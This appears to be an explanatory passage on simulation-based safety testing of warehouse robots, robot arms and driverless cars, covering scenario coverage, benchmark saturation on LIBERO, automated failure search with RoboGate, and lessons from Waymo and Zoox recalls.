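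However, if all three simulators leave out the dust on the floor, they may all miss the same 10%, and neither rule helps. Simulators that look separate often share parts. PolaRiS, SimFoundry and REALM all use Nvidia's Isaac software, so an error in its contact physics could affect all three. Simulators with different software may still use the same object models or the same recordings of how people walk, and the engineers who set up the test may make the same wrong assumption in each.

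When the layout changed in the arm study, GR00T N1.7 did better than π0 in all three simulators but worse on the real robot. The real ranking comes from only about 45 runs per policy, so chance may explain the difference. But developers who ran physical tests only where the simulators disagreed would never have checked this pair.

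## Does a fixed set of scenarios stay a fair test?

Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, a fixed suite never tests the situations that nobody thought of when writing it. The warehouse developers have a good reason to leave their 60 scenarios unchanged, since they can then compare this month's policy with last year's. But during that year they will have repaired the failures they saw, retrained on similar situations and kept whichever versions scored best, so the score may improve more than the robot's behaviour does.

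### How engineers choose scenarios

Accident records are an obvious first source of scenarios, and Waymo drew on police crash databases for its suite. The warehouse developers might read injury reports about forklifts. Such records show what has hurt people, but they mostly cover the mistakes of human drivers. A forklift driver may hit someone because the load blocks the view. A robot with cameras on every side is unlikely to do that, but it might mistake a worker in a reflective vest for a lamp, which is an error the developers won't find in forklift reports.

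Hazard analysis can identify accidents that haven't happened yet. Engineers work out how the robot could hurt someone by doing each of its tasks wrongly. For example, the robot might brake for a worker but set off again too soon. This suggests a scenario in which a worker stops to read a label, the robot waits, and the worker steps back just as it starts to move. The results depend on who takes part. If none of the engineers has worked a night shift, they may not know that someone switches off half the lights at ten.

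Recordings of robots in service provide realistic walking speeds, pauses and near misses, but most recorded hours are uneventful, and all come from sites that already have robots. Combining sources of scenarios helps but leaves gaps. Waymo, for example, found conflicts in road testing that its scenario suite lacked.

Engineers then turn each situation into many test cases by setting ranges for its parameters. If the fastest simulated worker walks at 2 metres per second, the suite will never include a worker running to the door at the end of a shift.

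### What a coverage figure means

Coverage is the share of a list of possibilities that a suite has tried. Suppose the warehouse scenarios have eight parameters, such as floor grip, lighting and the worker's pace, and the developers divide each into ten values. That makes 100 million (10^8) combinations. The suite's 3,000 runs can test at most 0.003% of them.

The developers could also report almost 100% coverage for the same runs by counting only pairs of values, such as a dim aisle with a fast worker. The table assumes that each run draws all eight values at random.

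| What has to occur together | Number of combinations | Share that 3,000 runs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 2,800 | Practically 100% |
| Three values | 56,000 | 95% |
| Four values | 700,000 | 26% |
| All eight values | 100 million | 0.003% |

Each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a particular combination of three values, so the chance that all 3,000 runs miss it is 5% (0.999^3,000).

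The high figures are still useful, because a fault that depends on only one or two conditions will probably show up. But if the robot hits someone only when the aisle is dim, the clothes are dark, the floor is wet and the bin is heavy, there is a 74% chance that the suite omits that combination. Even a combination in the suite may have been run only once, and a single pass is weak evidence that the robot is safe under those conditions.

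The low figure can mislead too. The 100 million combinations aren't equally likely or equally dangerous, and a few thousand of them might account for most of what the robot encounters in a working day. No coverage figure includes parameters the developers left out, such as smoke if they never thought of it.

### Policies that fit the benchmark

LIBERO shows how a fixed test can lose its value. This simulated benchmark consists of tasks for a robot arm, such as putting orange juice in a basket, with recorded demonstrations for training. Nearly all of Jain and colleagues' policies scored between 90% and 95% on it. *See What Matters*, a paper from May 2026, describes performance on LIBERO as highly saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise.

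In October 2025, two research teams altered the tasks to test how meaningful such scores were. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation, in which a policy reproduces movements from its training instead of understanding the instruction. The team changed the objects' positions, the wording of the instructions, the starting state and the surroundings. According to Kim's (2026) summary in *ROBOGATE*, policies that had scored above 90% fell to nearly zero.

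According to *See What Matters* (2026), *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) separates the effects of seven kinds of change, divided into 21 components. The table shows the percentage of changed tasks completed by OpenVLA and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, both tested in 2025. The last column is for MCF-Proto, a newer method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
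|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

OpenVLA completed 15.6% of the changed tasks overall and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. A policy trained with one camera position has had little chance to learn about others, so a low score after a camera move doesn't prove that it memorised the tasks or that its developers gamed the test. Whatever the cause, a buyer can't tell from a high LIBERO score what the arm will do after someone knocks its camera.

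The results for changed instructions fit the memorisation explanation better. OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of these tasks in LIBERO's Object group but only 53.2% in its Goal group. All the Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know what to do. In other groups, it may be able to recognise the task from the picture alone and ignore the instruction, in which case rewording it would not lower the score.

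Developers can adapt to the new test as well. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes a LIBERO-Plus dataset of 14,347 recorded episodes, about 31 hours at 20 frames per second. A policy trained on such data practises the kinds of change it will be tested on. Higher scores can also come from better design. The MCF-Proto team credits its gains to describing the arm's movements relative to the current observation instead of in fixed coordinates. That could help with camera positions outside the benchmark, but only tests outside the benchmark can confirm it.

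Even the difficulty ratings may become outdated. LIBERO-Plus sorted tasks into five levels by how many of four existing models could do them. A task that all four failed has the top rating, but a policy with different weaknesses may do it easily.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a follow-up, measures how far each policy falls from its own score under normal conditions. Two policies can both score 70% when conditions change, even though one fell from 98% and the other from 75%. Developers need both the drop and the final score, since a policy that always fails shows no drop.

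A fixed set of scenarios is still useful for comparing policies. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran each policy once on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks and counted the tasks that only one of two policies completed. With one underlying model, the paper's new method alone succeeded on 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and the baseline alone on 9. With another model, the counts were 31 and 28. The first result is clear evidence of an improvement on these tasks, but the second could easily be chance.

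### Searching for failures automatically

Engineers can have a program search for dangerous cases rather than wait for someone to think of them. The program samples the whole range of conditions, finds where passes turn into failures, and then runs more cases there. If the warehouse robot always stops for a worker who steps out three seconds ahead of it and never for one who steps out half a second ahead, more runs at those times add little. Runs in between show how much warning the robot needs.

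Kim's RoboGate framework does this for robot arms that pick up an object and put it down. The paper is a preprint, first dated March 2026, and all its runs were in simulation. The search varied eight parameters, including the object's weight, size and friction, the error in the arm's joint positions and the number of obstacles. The controller followed a script, so this part of the study didn't test a learned policy.

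The first stage used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each continuous range into as many slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice. That spreads the runs more evenly than purely random choice. For the second stage, the program split each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and kept those in which the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. It then ran another 10,000 cases within the narrowed ranges. These are the results for the Franka Panda arm:

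| Stage | Runs | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 10,000 | 6,668 | 66.7% |
| Narrowed range | 10,000 | 3,615 | 36.2% |
| Both | 20,000 | 10,283 | 51.4% |

Kim used the results to fit a formula for the friction μ at which the arm has an even chance of success with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 100-gram object needs a friction of about 0.43 for an even chance of success. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so anyone planning to use the formula should check it first. An even chance is also too low a threshold for real work. Kim's pass mark is 92% success with no collisions, and in the same fitted model the 100-gram object reaches 92% success at a friction of about 1.11, near the top of the tested range.

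The evidence that the second stage helped is modest. Kim fitted a model to predict failures and measured it by the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both, but the second model also had twice as much data. Kim also reports 0.754 for a uniform search of 20,000 runs, but lists only 10,000 uniform runs on this arm. By Kim's measure, the second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, less than the roughly 40% expected from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges.

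This kind of search can also miss a fault that needs two conditions at once. Suppose the warehouse robot fails only when the floor grip is in its lowest tenth and the worker's pace is in its highest tenth. Each of those bins then has a 90% success rate, because the other condition is outside its failing range in nine runs out of ten. Both rates are above the 70% cutoff, so the program wouldn't choose those bins for more runs.

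### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

Between Kim's two stages, the share of failures fell from 66.7% to 36.2% only because the mix of cases changed, as the arm's controller stayed the same. A search aimed at the worst conditions could have raised the share towards 100%.

Even the first stage doesn't estimate how often the arm would fail in a factory. Its friction and weight values came from wide ranges, with no data on how often a factory handles slippery or heavy objects. Developers would need that data to correct the result by weighting each case according to how often it occurs.

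A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the robot may be safe or the failures may lie in conditions the program seldom tried.

Kim's paper gives little attention to what may be its most useful result for judging fixed suites. A scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios in RoboGate's fixed suite, while Kim's scripted controller on the same type of arm failed two-thirds of the 10,000 uniform runs. The comparison shows that a perfect score on 68 cases establishes little about the wider range of conditions. It doesn't show that the controller is bad, because the uniform runs included some extreme conditions.

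Kim puts more emphasis on seven learned models, all of which failed all 68 scenarios. One of them, a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 with further training on LIBERO, had scored 97.65% on a group of LIBERO tasks in a different simulator. Kim takes this as proof that academic benchmarks don't predict readiness for industry. That may be true, but complete failure even in the easiest scenarios could also come from how Kim connected the models to the simulator. For example, GR00T had trained with two cameras, while Kim describes one camera feed in the test set-up. The scripted controller's perfect score doesn't rule out a connection problem, since a script can use known object positions instead of the camera.

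### Failures that surfaced in use

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood carried the car into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that it was the second such incident in the city that month. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where they could drive in bad weather while it worked on a permanent repair.

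Waymo could already simulate floods. In February, it had presented a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, with examples that included a residential street under standing water with floating furniture (Waymo, 2026). The company didn't say whether it had run pass-or-fail tests of its cars on flooded higher-speed roads, and it didn't mention simulated tests in its recall filing.

Engineers would need to know which tests already existed to choose the right repair for the suite. If no scenario included deep water, they can add one. If they had tested such a scenario but counted only collisions as failures, a car that slowed down and drove into the water could have passed, so they need a stricter rule. If the simulated water was too shallow or didn't push the car, they have to correct the simulator.

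Zoox recalled 105 driverless taxis in July because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. An empty car had driven into the scene of a fire on 20 June, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out traffic cones yet. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox's software update "enhances existing capability" to deal with smoke, so the company had evidently considered smoke before. The filing doesn't describe how Zoox had tested that capability.

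The hazard may be more common across the industry than the one such event at Zoox suggests. NHTSA's head told driverless-car companies that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Large fleets also meet unusual situations often. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026), so a situation that arises once in a million trips would come up about every two weeks.

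A third recall shows why engineers should add more than the exact incident to their test suite. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: failing to recognise the construction zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A test that copied the Phoenix ramps might have missed the second cause.

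Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed motorway lanes and others hadn't stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A further recall over closed lanes suggests that they need to be tested in a range of scenarios, with different signs, cones, traffic and road layouts. It doesn't prove that the June repair failed, since the causes may differ.

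Recalls give a one-sided view of simulated testing because they include only the failures it missed. Nobody outside these companies can tell how many failures it caught before release.

### Keeping the suite useful

The warehouse developers could keep a fixed core of perhaps 40 scenarios to compare policies over several years, but everyone would learn what is in it. When they add harder scenarios, they should report those results separately or also run the old policy on the new scenarios, so that the failure rates stay comparable.

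A hidden set of scenarios helps show whether improvements on the core set carry over to other situations. Someone outside the development team writes and keeps the hidden scenarios, and the team gets only the result. An assessor's confirmatory tests of a driverless car could serve this purpose if the manufacturer doesn't know the scenarios in advance.

A hidden set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, even if nobody leaks it. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a policy on the same 100 hidden cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 10%. If the versions fail independently, the best one will appear to fail in only about 5% of cases. The developers might believe they had halved the failure rate when they had only picked the luckiest version. Whoever keeps the hidden set should therefore limit the number of attempts and save some cases for a single test before release.

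Keeping cases hidden also makes the robot harder to fix. If it hits a worker in a hidden case, the engineers need the log to find out why, but once they have seen the log, the case is no longer hidden and someone has to write a replacement. Mistakes in hidden cases can also go unnoticed for longer because fewer people check those cases.

Varying existing scenarios takes less work than writing new ones. A program can draw new positions, timings and lighting for every release, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed by repeating a memorised movement. To keep the comparison fair, the developers have to run both the old and the new policy on the new cases, which doubles the computing time. The variations still come from the same ranges, so a program that only moves racks and changes the lighting will never test a policy in smoke.

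Incidents reveal situations that developers missed, and the legal duty to monitor driverless cars after release should reveal more. Engineers can turn one flood into a family of test cases by varying the water's depth, the car's speed, the light and whether the car in front drives through. They should also test for the opposite mistake, where the car stops and blocks the road. In November, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic during flooding in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A rule that only forbids driving into deep water would pass a car that stops and blocks an ambulance.

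Some cases stop being informative because every new policy passes them. A benchmark for ranking policies can drop these, but a safety suite should keep them, because a retrained policy may fail cases it used to pass, as Li and colleagues' planner did. The warehouse developers can take such cases out of the headline score and still run them before every release, which takes little effort. They can retire a case when it no longer matches the robot's work, for instance because the customer has removed the racks.
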